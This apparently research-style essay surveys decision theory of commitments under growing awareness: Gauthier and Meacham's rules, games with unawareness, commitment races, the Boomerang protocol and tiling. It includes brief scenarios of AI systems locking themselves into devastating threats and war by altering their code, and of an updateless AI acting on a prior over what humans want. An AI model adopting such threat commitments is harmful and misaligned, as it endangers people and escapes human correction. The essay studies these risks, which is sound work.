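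Gauthier allows in a footnote that people may reasonably change their minds when they find that a situation was not what they thought, but he leaves the matter for another occasion. His rule can still be applied to awareness growth. The hitchhiker would compare the 900 she gets by paying with the 1,000e she could have expected without a promise, so she would pay as long as e is at most 0.9, as an open-minded hitchhiker would.

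The two approaches differ when a misfortune the farmer had never imagined makes her promise worthless to her. Gauthier's rule releases her, however likely the misfortune was. An open-minded farmer who thinks she should have given it a probability of 0.2 keeps her promise, because a policy of keeping it is worth 6.4 and her neighbour would not have helped under any weaker policy. If she thought the right probability was 0.05, she would break her promise. Her neighbour would have helped even if he had foreseen so small a risk of default, so a policy of defaulting only in that case would not have lost her his help.

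### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a theory that treats threats and promises alike. Meacham developed it in reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had shown that standard decision theory can lead an agent to disaster if she cannot bind herself. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many ever smaller pieces and will have her expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many of them. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed her inability to bind herself rather than the theory. Meacham answers that another rule would let her avoid disaster without binding.

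Under his rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the beginning. She evaluates a complete strategy S by

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

adding up over every way w that the world might be. Here iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence (degree of belief) in w on the supposition that she follows S. She then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. What she has learned still affects her choice, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. It does not affect which strategy counts as best.

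On this theory, Alice dares back and the hitchhiker pays, provided those were the best plans at the outset. This holds even though Alice's threat has already failed when she has to carry it out, while the hitchhiker's promise has already worked.

The obvious objection to cohesive decision theory is that people should do what seems reasonable given what they believe now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing it. He thinks we should choose between the theories by how plausible their recommendations are, and he admits that his own makes some strange ones. In one case, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. On one version of the theory, she should leave the second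 box, even though she can see a thousand dollars in it.

How growing awareness affects an agent's commitments depends on what "initial credences" means. Meacham does not discuss unawareness, but he offers several readings of the term. It could mean the credences the agent actually started with, though he thinks giving those such authority is arbitrary. On this reading she is in effect closed-minded, because a possibility she had never conceived of played no part in her choice of strategy and cannot change it later. Meacham prefers to use her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. If those ought to cover everything she can now conceive of, they change with each discovery, and she behaves like an open-minded agent. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Presumably such a subject would have thought of everything from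 the start, so the standard for the agent's commitments would never change, but the agent could only guess what it required.

The table shows what the theories recommend once the discovery has been made, treating each commitment on its own.

| Revised prior | Gauthier's 1994 rule | Meacham, actual first credences | Meacham, ur-priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, p = 0.05 | swerve | dare | dare |
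| Chicken, p = 0.2 | swerve | dare | swerve |
| Hitchhiker, e = 0.5 | pay | pay | pay |
| Hitchhiker, e = 0.95 | refuse | pay | refuse |

A counterpart who wants certainty would prefer to deal with the agent in the third column, who never changes course. But the driver gains little from this unless he thinks the hitchhiker is likely to settle on a very high e. A predictor facing Alice, by contrast, has to know which theory she follows and, if she uses ur-priors, which number she will choose.

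In another of Meacham's awkward cases, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will stick to it. An agent who chose her commitments this way would ignore the chance of breaking them, which her counterpart has to estimate.

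## What the counterpart is aware of and can predict

To estimate how likely a committer is to change her mind, a counterpart needs some idea of what she has and has not thought of. Standard game theory does not model this, because it assumes that all the players know the same game, including every move anyone could make. Games with unawareness drop this assumption.

### Games that the players see differently

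Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, whose branches are the moves available at each point. Heifetz and colleagues use a collection of trees instead. The largest tree contains every course of play that is really possible. Each smaller tree leaves out some branches and shows the game as some player sees it at some point. The collection is partially ordered. One tree ranks above another if it contains everything in the other, and two trees have no ranking if each omits something the other contains.

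In ordinary game theory, an information set is the set of positions that a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn. Here it also shows how much of the game she conceives of, because it may lie in a smaller tree than the one in which play takes place. Suppose a customer walks out with goods because he is confused, and the shopkeeper is unaware that this can happen. Her information set lies in a tree where everyone who takes goods is a thief. The framework also requires her to expect that she will keep seeing the game as she does now. She cannot foresee discovering that a customer might be confused, since she would need the larger tree to do so.

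Deleting the missing moves and analysing what is left does not work, as Heifetz and colleagues show with an example of two friends who want to attend a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky. There is also a Mozart concert in a distant town, which he can reach only if she lends him her car, and lending it would give her a payoff of 2. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she is hoping for the payoff of 3 she gets when they both hear Bach, so he goes to Bach. Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in their own town and he has never heard of it. If she doesn't mention it, he cannot infer anything from her silence, and he may go to either Bach or Stravinsky.

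A commitment that relies on a visible sacrifice has the same weakness, because it persuades only a counterpart who knows what the committer gave up. Schipper (2021) describes a way around this in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*. In a similar game played twice, one player has an outside option worth 2 that the other is unaware of. She takes it in the first round, which shows him that it exists. When she passes it up in the second round, he can infer that she expects to get more than 2.

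Being unaware of something differs from giving it a probability of zero. A decision maker who gets puzzling advice from an expert could still work out the reason for it if she had merely given that reason zero probability, but not if she had never conceived of it.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, define a separate "augmented game" for each view of the situation, one for an all-knowing modeller and one for every game that some player might take to be the real one. Each augmented game specifies what players are aware of whenever they move, and a further rule gives the game that the player about to move believes she is in. The basic version limits what a player can predict about others, because she cannot think of another player as aware of something that she is unaware of herself.

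### What an unaware player can commit to

A strategy in ordinary game theory is a complete plan, but an unaware player cannot plan for situations she cannot imagine. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give her a separate "local strategy" for each game she might come to believe in. They don't require these strategies to be related, because discovering a new move may lead her to change everything. Heifetz and colleagues add that a player whose awareness has grown once may suspect that it will grow again. They prefer to treat what her strategy specifies for later as her present belief about what she will do, rather than as a binding plan.

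If the shopkeeper is open-minded, a notice that she prosecutes everyone expresses a belief of this kind.

A committer who knows that her list of cases is incomplete can promise that the outcome will have some general property, instead of promising a particular act. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, study how to design a mechanism, such as an auction for a building contract, without knowing everything that might affect the cost. One bidder may know that the ground near railway stations can contain unexploded bombs. The designer cannot announce an outcome for every case, but she can promise whichever outcome is efficient given everything the bidders bring to light, and a court could check afterwards whether she kept her word. The shopkeeper could likewise promise to prosecute whenever doing so is worthwhile as a policy, but a thief would learn much less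 about what will happen to him than he would from a promise of a particular act.

### Ruling out incredible threats

A threat to blow up the world if someone cheats at a game can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The threat does no harm as long as nobody cheats, but if someone does, it is hard to believe that the player who made it would carry it out. One defence of such equilibria is to suppose that each player hands the game over to a computer program and leaves. Nobody can then rewrite the program, so it will carry out the threat.

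Some threats are credible only because the player cannot rewrite the program that will carry them out. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that these threats stop being credible when awareness can grow, because a player who discovers new moves has to write a new program. They conclude that it matters even more under unawareness to use a solution concept that excludes threats that are not credible.

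Rêgo and Halpern's generalized sequential equilibrium treats a player as a different agent for each game she might believe she is playing. Each agent must choose a best response at every point where she might have to move, even one that nobody expects play to reach, and her beliefs can cover only courses of play she considers possible. They prove that every game with awareness has such an equilibrium.

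The concept excludes too much when applied to the shop. It rules out the shopkeeper's threat whether or not she has ever thought of confused customers, because prosecuting any theft loses her $200. Rewriting the program also damages threats less than Rêgo and Halpern suggest, because an open-minded shopkeeper, who judges from time 0, may write the same program again.

### What rationalizability adds

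An equilibrium also requires players to know how the others will play, usually from having played before. Schipper (2021) argues that discovery can destroy this knowledge. In his first example, a principal delegates a job to an agent, unaware of one of the agent's options. The agent takes this option and gets 10, while the principal gets 0. Every solution concept he reviews predicts this outcome, but it cannot be repeated, because the next time the principal knows about the option and does the job herself.

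Schipper proves that in a finite game such discoveries must eventually stop. After that, the players' own conduct no longer changes the game, though they may still be unaware of a great deal. If no confused customer ever comes in, the shopkeeper and the thieves could go on indefinitely with a threat that one such customer would have undone.

Rationalizability does not rely on established habits. It starts with what a player might reasonably do given some belief about the others, then rules out beliefs on which the others behave unreasonably, and repeats the process. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2011, revised April 2026) shows that deleting strategies from a table gives the same result. The procedure deletes a player's strategy if, once play has reached some point, an alternative would do better whatever the others did. With unawareness, if a plan is unreasonable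 in the small game that an unaware player believes in, the procedure must also delete every strategy containing that plan from the larger games.

In the paper's example, Rowena can tell Colin about an option, M, or keep quiet. If she tells him, he will choose it. If she doesn't, he thinks he has only two options, B and S, and S is worse for him whatever she does. Rowena can predict that he will then choose B, and she does best by keeping quiet. She predicts this by reasoning within his smaller game, which she knows is incomplete. An aware thief can predict the shopkeeper in the same way. He can work out what she intends now from the game she thinks she is playing, and what she will do later from the game she will think she is playing by then. Under the paper's test of rationality, a choice is rational if it is best from the current point on. The shopkeeper judges from the outset, so the thief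 has to replace that test with another.

Schipper also discusses a more cautious version called prudent rationalizability. Under the ordinary version, a player may make an opponent aware of an action that would be disastrous for him, because he may believe that she won't take it. A driver who told his passenger about free patrols, confident that she would pay anyway, would be imprudent in this sense.

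### Four combinations of awareness

Suppose now that the shopkeeper is open-minded and the thieves know it. As before, after considering confused customers, she keeps her threat if she thinks she should have expected one a year, and drops it if she thinks she should have expected four. Call the threat sound if she would keep it after considering them. The table assumes that a thief who is aware of confused customers can tell whether she would settle on one or four.

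| Who is aware of confused customers | She would expect one a year | She would expect four a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | believed and sound | not believed |
| Only the thief | believed and sound | discounted, though sincere |
| Only the shopkeeper | believed and sound | believed but unsound |
| Neither | believed and sound | believed but unsound |

Unawareness does not weaken a threat that the shopkeeper would carry out anyway. In the last column, if both sides are aware, she has nothing left to discover. She knows that prosecuting everyone would cost her $800 a year to prevent $500 of theft, and the thief knows that she knows this.

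If only the thief is aware, she means her threat and he ignores it. But he may be unsure which number she will choose. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would choose one high enough to make her drop the threat, and he steals only if the chance of her dropping it is above 0.5. If she has an even chance of thinking of confused customers before she deals with him, the overall chance that she drops the threat is 0.3, so he stays away. But he can give her the idea himself by pleading confusion when she catches him, which raises the chance to 0.6, so he steals.

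If only the shopkeeper is aware of confused customers, her notice is a bluff. A thief who has never thought of them works out that the threat saves her $500 a year, so he leaves the goods alone. He cannot suspect her real reason for not prosecuting, because he is unaware of it. It is therefore in her interest to let confused customers go quietly.

If neither side is aware that a confused customer might walk out with something, nobody is bluffing. The threat works until this happens and the shopkeeper, after thinking it over, stops prosecuting. If it actually happens four times a year, the threat will last about three months on average.

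All this assumes that each side knows what the other is aware of. Mistakes about that can hurt both of them, even when both have thought of everything. In an example from Rêgo and Halpern, one player wrongly believes that the other has never thought of a certain move. He makes the move, expecting a reply that suits him. She was already aware of it and replies differently, so he gets −10 and she gets −1. If he had known she was aware of it, both would have got 1. Similarly, suppose the shopkeeper has already allowed for one confused customer a year, but a thief thinks the possibility hasn't occurred to her. He steals, pleads confusion and ends up in court, which costs him $5 and her $200. She could have avoided this by adding to her notice that she has heard that excuse before.

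A promise can also fail because the other player doubts that the promiser is aware of the promised action. Halpern and Rêgo describe a game in which A can stop, giving both players 1, or let B move. B's better reply gives A 2 and B 3, and B's only other reply gives A 0 and B 2. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B is unaware of the better reply. A's expected payoff from letting B move is 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 only if p is below 1/2. At p = 0.6, A stops, even if B is aware of the better reply and would choose it.

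### Suspecting an unknown trigger

Many counterparts fit none of these four cases. For example, a lender may know that borrowers sometimes find reasons not to repay that nobody had imagined, but be unable to name one. Halpern and Rêgo represent such a suspicion with a "virtual move", a placeholder for something a player thinks could happen but cannot describe. The player assigns rough payoffs to it, much as a chess program scores a position after searching to a certain depth. They suggest that a country may be more willing to seek peace if it suspects its enemy has some unknown technology.

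The lender also needs a probability that something new will turn up. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give conditions on a person's choices under which she acts as if she assigned a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences that may not exist. Schipper, in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers someone who cannot form beliefs about particular objects she has never conceived of, but can form beliefs about how often something new will turn up. Schipper relates these beliefs to probability models that sort observations into kinds without a list of the kinds in advance.

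In the simplest of these models, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind, after m observations, is

θ / (θ + m),

where θ is larger the more variety one expects. Take θ = 2, let each observation be an occasion on which the commitment fell due, and suppose that half of all new situations lead the committer to abandon it. The chance that she abandons it next time is then 1/(2 + m). A thief who tolerates doubt up to 1/2 is deterred once he has seen a single case. A lender who earns $5 on a loan of $100, and loses the whole $100 if the borrower defaults, can tolerate doubt only up to 5/105, or 1/21. He needs to have seen at least 20.

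This calculation assumes that future situations will resemble past ones. It is far too optimistic when the counterpart faces someone looking for something new, such as a lawyer the borrower hires to find a way out of the contract. It also offers little assurance about agents with no record. The early AI systems that concern Macé and colleagues would commit themselves in a hurry, with short records and probably a great deal left to discover.

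A suspicious counterpart might try to find out more. Schipper (2021) sketches a game in which a player who suspects there is a move he does not know about gives up a guaranteed payoff of 4 for an action that otherwise offers only 3, to see what happens. A thief could likewise take something trivial to test the shopkeeper, though the test may give her the idea that ends her threat. Others may refuse to take part. Pram and Schipper note that bidders in their scheme might do so if they realise they may be unaware of something, because the scheme can charge them when someone else raises a matter they had missed.

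### Simulating an open-minded agent

A capable enough counterpart might try to simulate the committer instead of relying on her record. Macé and colleagues remark, without developing the point, that a closed-minded policy may be easier for other agents to simulate than an open-minded one, which could make it a more effective commitment.

An open-minded shopkeeper is probably harder for a thief to predict than a closed-minded one. He needs to know only which policy the closed-minded shopkeeper adopted. To predict the open-minded one, he has to know whether she will think of confused customers in time, what else she will think of along with them, and how she will set her new prior. Her principles for setting priors may also change on reflection, and he would have to predict that too.

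Macé and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor in their example is aware of everything from the start, so it avoids part of this difficulty. A predictor that is unaware of the trigger can, at best, use a placeholder for the discovery. Without one, it will treat an open-minded agent as closed-minded and trust her too much.

Running an exact copy of the agent would help, since the copy might come up with the idea that the predictor lacks. But this works only for discoveries the agent would make by thinking. If she would get the idea from a customer's excuse or a chance remark, the predictor has to supply the copy with the same words, which means also predicting much of the world around her.

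But the thief only has to predict whether the shopkeeper's number will be above or below 2.5, not its exact value. If every sensible way of setting her prior gives a number between zero and one, an open-minded shopkeeper is about as easy to predict as a closed-minded one. If the sensible answers range from two to three, he would need to know her method in detail.

Being hard to simulate does not always weaken an agent's commitment. In Chicken, a predictor that can only estimate Alice's choice swerves whenever its doubt about her commitment is below 0.9, so an open-minded Alice might deter it because it could not work out what she would do. The lender can tolerate a doubt of only 1 in 21, so he would much rather deal with a borrower he can predict.

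## Fixing the policy, or fixing the rule for revising it

An agent could spare its counterparts this guesswork by choosing one policy and never revising it. The lender would know what to expect, and the thief could find out by reading the notice. Such an agent may also feel pressure to choose early, before it has thought of many possibilities.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how they came to face their present options. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and yield to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others, like a driver in Chicken who throws her steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does.

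Whether an agent commits first depends mainly on which commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. A driver who throws out his steering wheel at noon, unaware that the other driver did so at eleven, has not given way to her. Agents can therefore gain by committing before they learn much about each other, even though all of them would do better if they learned more first. Going updateless is an extreme case, because it amounts to making very many commitments at once.

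Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could end. Two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

Both solutions are defensible ways to share a gain. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Carla and Ben have 100 units to split, and Ben has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Since Carla could get as much as 100 and Ben only 50, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 67 and him about 33. If Carla follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben follows Nash, she asks for 67, he asks for 50, and each thinks the other is trying to force an unfair split.

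Open-mindedness could prevent this war, which would cost each of them 100. When Carla first hears of Ben's idea of fairness, she asks what share r of counterparts she should have expected to hold it. Insisting on 67 is worth 67(1 − r) − 100r, and asking for 50 is worth 50, so she lowers her demand once r passes about 1/10. Ben might come down to 33 by similar reasoning. Their demands would then be compatible, with 17 units left to divide.

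People seldom fight wars of this kind, but Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might, because an AI system could adopt a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and it might be harder to retaliate against than a person and less concerned about its reputation. He does not think disaster is the default, and he isn't certain the problem is big. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several of the usual arguments for this overconfident. Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to commit himself.

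### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent could later become closed-minded, but Macé and colleagues think it would want to only if at least one of three conditions holds. Revising might take more computation than keeping a fixed policy. The agent might believe that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. Or others might respond differently to a fixed policy, for instance because they can simulate it more easily.

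Alice would need one of these even though her open-mindedness left her much worse off in Chicken. Suppose that before the game she assigns probability c to facing an opponent she hasn't thought of who would crash into her whatever she did. As before, always daring is worthwhile only if c is below 1/10. In that case, an open-minded Alice who later settled on the same estimate of c would deter the predictor just as well as one who had fixed her policy. She gains by fixing her policy only if she trusts her present estimate more than the one she would make later, if the predictor cannot follow her later reasoning, or if she wants to avoid the effort of the review.

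All three can happen in a shop. The shopkeeper might lose a day's work whenever a customer came up with a new excuse. A persuasive thief might talk her into expecting far more confused customers than she should. And some thieves might not believe that a shopkeeper who listens to excuses will prosecute anyone.

One defence of open-mindedness is that it can itself lead an agent to fix its policy when the agent knows of a specific harm in staying open, such as punishment by other agents for revising. Without a specific reason, the argument goes, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open will do more harm than good. That seems fair for beliefs, but an agent in a commitment race has such a reason, because its rivals are watching for any sign that it will back down.

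### What a fixed policy costs

Carla and Ben's war is the most dramatic harm caused by a fixed policy. A more ordinary problem is that a discovery can make the policy impossible to follow. The agent must then either follow the closest policy it can still carry out or become open-minded in that case. Suppose the shopkeeper has fixed on prosecuting everyone and then learns that the law forbids the prosecution of young children. The closest policy might be to sue the parents or to ban the child from the shop, depending on what "closest" means, and the difference matters a great deal to a thief with a nine-year-old accomplice. If the shopkeeper becomes open-minded instead, thieves have a reason to look for ways to make her policy impossible to follow.

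A fixed policy can also be too soft. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In an example DiGiovanni gave in June 2025, Alice is worried about conflict with Bob and commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She has not thought of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed policy of accepting an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

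Suppose the sum is $100 and an even split is fair. Bob offers Alice $21 and keeps $79. Under her fixed policy, she accepts. Under Yudkowsky's policy, she would accept with a probability just below 50/79, or about 0.63, so Bob could expect slightly less than $50. If he can foresee this, he offers her half. If he offers $21 regardless, Yudkowsky's policy gets her only about $13 on average, instead of $21. An open-minded Alice who learned of the policy would still switch to it, provided she thought she should have expected fewer than about 79% of Bobs to offer $21 regardless.

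Alice's discovery here makes her stand firm, whereas her discovery in Chicken made her give way, and Bob is now the one with a reason to keep quiet. A counterpart who hopes to profit from an agent's open-mindedness therefore takes a risk, since he may not know whether the next discovery will make her give way or stand firm.

### Racing to shape the other side's prior

Open-mindedness may not end these races, because agents can influence each other's reconstructed priors, as Kokotajlo pointed out in the discussion of Macé and colleagues' post. If an agent behaves in a crazy way that the others had not imagined, they may add such behaviour to their priors and give it a substantial probability. They may then think they should have adopted a policy of complying. Knowing this, agents would hurry to commit to strange strategies so that others would become aware of those strategies and comply.

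The reply was that open-minded revision gives others an incentive only to make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know about from the start. It also removes one motive for haste, because the agent can keep thinking of new possibilities without being bound by decisions it made before thinking of them. Kokotajlo granted that a prior might be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since behaviour that an agent has already conceived of does not change its prior. He was sure this would not solve the whole problem, and wanted to see in more detail how much of it would be solved.

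Strange behaviour alone should not sway Alice much, since she judges from time 0. But the number of crazy opponents she should have expected may depend on her own policy. Many opponents will commit to daring if they know that she gives way, but few will if they know that she dares back.

Alice can escape this circle by judging each policy by how many opponents would commit to daring in response to it. Suppose half of all opponents would commit to daring if she swerved, but only one in fifty would if she always dared. Always daring is then worth −0.2 and swerving −1, so she should dare. Always daring deters only opponents who know her policy when they commit. Kokotajlo's racers commit before they know it, so her policy cannot deter them, and for her purposes they are crazy predictors. If they make up more than a tenth of her opponents, she should swerve.

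### Backing down, and the Boomerang protocol

Promising to back down on seeing an incompatible commitment avoids the worst outcomes, but it encourages the other side to demand more. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. One asks for $60 but promises to take whatever is left if she finds that the other has already committed himself to more than $40. They will never fight, but he can now demand $99, as long as he makes sure she knows about it. Each would therefore prefer that the other make the promise. To discourage high demands, the agent who backs down has to do so in a way that costs the other side something, as Yudkowsky's policy does.

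A protocol called Boomerang instead regulates who may back down and when. The parties publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. A commitment becomes binding only at its freeze time, a fixed period after publication, and its maker can revoke it until then. Before the freeze time, the maker submits a final decision, scrambled so that nobody can read it yet, and reveals it afterwards. This decision may depend on another party's decision only if that party's commitment freezes earlier.

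In one game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by daring while the other swerves, and loses 20 by swerving. The revocable period lasts one minute.

- At 0:01, Alice commits to daring. Her commitment will freeze at 1:01.
- At 0:02, Bob commits to daring too, because the news of Alice's commitment has not reached him. His will freeze at 1:02.
- At 0:53, Bob sends in a scrambled decision to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers.
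- At 0:55, Alice sends in a scrambled decision to keep hers.
- After both commitments have frozen, the drivers reveal their decisions. Alice's commitment becomes binding, Bob's lapses, and he swerves.

The secrecy is meant to prevent a second race. If Alice could prove at 0:30 that she would keep her commitment, Bob would try to prove at 0:29 that he would keep his. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a final decision before the freeze time can cancel the commitment, so if Alice showed Bob her decision, he would cancel her commitment.

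A further rule lets them improve on this result. At 0:37, Bob might offer that they both stop, with him declaring Alice the braver driver and paying her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. But Alice needs to know that he will keep the bargain, and his new commitment freezes after hers. The rule lets Bob allow her earlier decision to depend on his later one, and lets her refuse.

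Alice, who moved first, loses nothing under Boomerang, contrary to one critic's argument that she would be better off with a commitment nobody could talk her out of. Her decision freezes before Bob's, and Bob cannot make her decision depend on his. The protocol mainly helps a second mover who committed only because he had not yet heard about the first. It is much weaker against agents who can make credible commitments elsewhere. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to scramble and submit it, which would make the announcement believable before the freeze time.

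Boomerang leaves some room for awareness growth. During the revocable period, the parties can look for unforeseen clashes between their commitments without first listing every commitment that others might make. If they discover a clash after the freeze, it is too late to revise the commitments. Carla and Ben, who meet years after committing themselves, would need a revocable period lasting years, during which nobody could rely on their commitments.

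### Committing to a rule of revision

An agent could also leave its policy open and fix only the rule for revising it. The open-mindedness that Macé and colleagues prefer is such a rule, as is their unexploitable version, but it covers only new possibilities and, perhaps, new principles for setting priors. An agent might be mistaken about much else, including what makes a decision good. DiGiovanni therefore describes "really open-minded updatelessness", under which the agent accepts any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse.

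It is difficult to define that wiser self. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at time 0. It defines "maximally wise" using its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and view of what the world is made of. Later it stops believing in Bayesian epistemology and no longer thinks in terms of priors. Its commitment still requires it to reason like a Bayesian, although it never meant to lock that in.

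The shopkeeper could make the same mistake. She might commit to doing what she would have wanted if she had known everything economists know about deterrence. If she later came to think that prosecuting confused people is wrong whatever it does for her profits, her rule would still require her to decide based on the economics of deterrence.

She could avoid this by leaving "wise" undefined, but then a thief could hardly predict what she would do. The more exactly she defines her wiser self, the better he can predict her, but the more of today's assumptions she keeps. DiGiovanni leaves open how much an agent must specify before locking in the rule, and how it could tell that it had specified enough. The agent may also be unaware of the things that would show its definition is bad.

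### Learning and strategic firmness

Martín Soto argues that the underlying conflict is between learning and strategic firmness. If an agent lets its move depend on its opponent's, it gives the opponent power over it, but if it ignores the opponent, it may crash. Even thinking hard about what the opponent will do is a way of learning about the opponent. An agent afraid of discovering something it would have to respond to might therefore commit after three seconds' thought. It cannot avoid this conflict by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness does not remove the conflict and is better understood as a search for partial commitments that look safe given what the agent currently knows.

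Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. This is a good answer when the past self had a view on the matter. But when an agent becomes aware of something its past self had not conceived of, there is no earlier view to follow. The open-minded agent has to supply one afterwards, and the normal predictor in Chicken exploited this.

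Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is more concerned with commitments that are too firm. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 provided you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying looks excellent, so an updateless agent pays. Now suppose Omega repeats the request every week, always about the same toss. Paying looks just as good from the original prior, so the agent pays every week forever. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

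Demski's other example is an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of waking up in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. If the rewards are large enough, this agent refuses Omega's deals on Earth however long it lives there. Broad priors include many such odd possibilities, but an agent can hardly learn what kind of world it is in without a broad prior. Demski therefore considers, but does not quite endorse as a norm, a condition called eventual learning, under which the agent takes every piece of evidence into account sooner or later.

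Eventual learning would make commitments much less reliable than open-mindedness does. An open-minded borrower goes back on her promise only if she thinks of something new. A borrower who satisfies eventual learning will eventually also take into account that she already has the money. She might repay a loan due next month but default on one due in thirty years, so the lender needs to know how slowly she learns.

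*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns this into a definite procedure. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, it does what an ordinary agent that updates on evidence would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. In Demski's example, an AI system is unsure whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out. Each hypothesis cares about what happens in both worlds. A rainbow is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a puppy is worth 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows therefore has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making whatever humans turn out to want. A standard updateless system makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. Under Demski's procedure it makes puppies, because the puppy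 hypothesis would never agree to a policy that gives it nothing.

One reader replied that if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is the right answer. The procedure also causes a problem for commitments in Chicken, where the two hypotheses are that the predictor is normal and that it is crazy. The fallback is to swerve after seeing the predictor dare, which gives Alice −1 on either hypothesis. Always daring would raise this to 0 if the predictor is normal but lower it to −10 if it is crazy, so the crazy-predictor hypothesis blocks it, however improbable that hypothesis is. Unless the two hypotheses can trade over something else, Alice never deters anyone. A rule that protects every hypothesis from a bad prior can thus make her give up threats that even an open-minded agent would have kept.

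### Whether successors would keep the rule

A counterpart who relies on an agent's rule for revising its policy also needs to know that the agent won't replace that rule. *Seeking Collaborators* describes this as the tiling problem, the question of when one agent (the predecessor) would choose to modify another (its successor). The two are usually the same agent at different times. Defenders of strict updatelessness argue that an agent that departs from it has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had shown that even a strictly updateless agent would not rewrite itself.

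Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, then proved that it would, under certain assumptions. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, a condition they call fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

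Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent could choose all its responses in advance. They want a predecessor to be able to trust a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They prove a second result for an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This result needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and separate choices must not work against one another. The agent must also be able to judge how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. For agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities, Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, reports that basic tiling seems to work if the agent proves that there will be safety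 proofs in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly.

None of this yet covers an agent whose awareness grows, because the theorems of Demski and colleagues assume a fixed prior and a fixed list of possible observations. An open-minded agent's successor may have a longer list and a new prior. Demski and colleagues do recognise a closely related problem. An agent with limited computing power can believe almost anything before it has had time to think, so the policy it would have chosen then is more or less arbitrary. They would like such an agent to let better information override a bad prior whenever that benefits it.

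Another version of Omega's game illustrates the idea. Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and on tails pays $100 to anyone it predicts would have paid. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what she would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if she estimates the probability of heads at more than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them. This suggests that a borrower can safely respond to whatever the lender allowed for when he predicted her, but should otherwise keep her promise. There are so far only conjectures about how to build an agent that reasons this way about its own unfinished thinking.

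The fairness assumption is a more serious obstacle for agents that want others to believe them. Two borrowers might behave identically, both repaying every loan, while one has a fixed policy and the other reviews hers each time. A lender who can simulate only the first will lend only to her. The second borrower then has a good reason to make herself closed-minded, or to hand her affairs to a closed-minded successor. The theorems do not rule this out, because the lender's behaviour breaks the fairness assumption.

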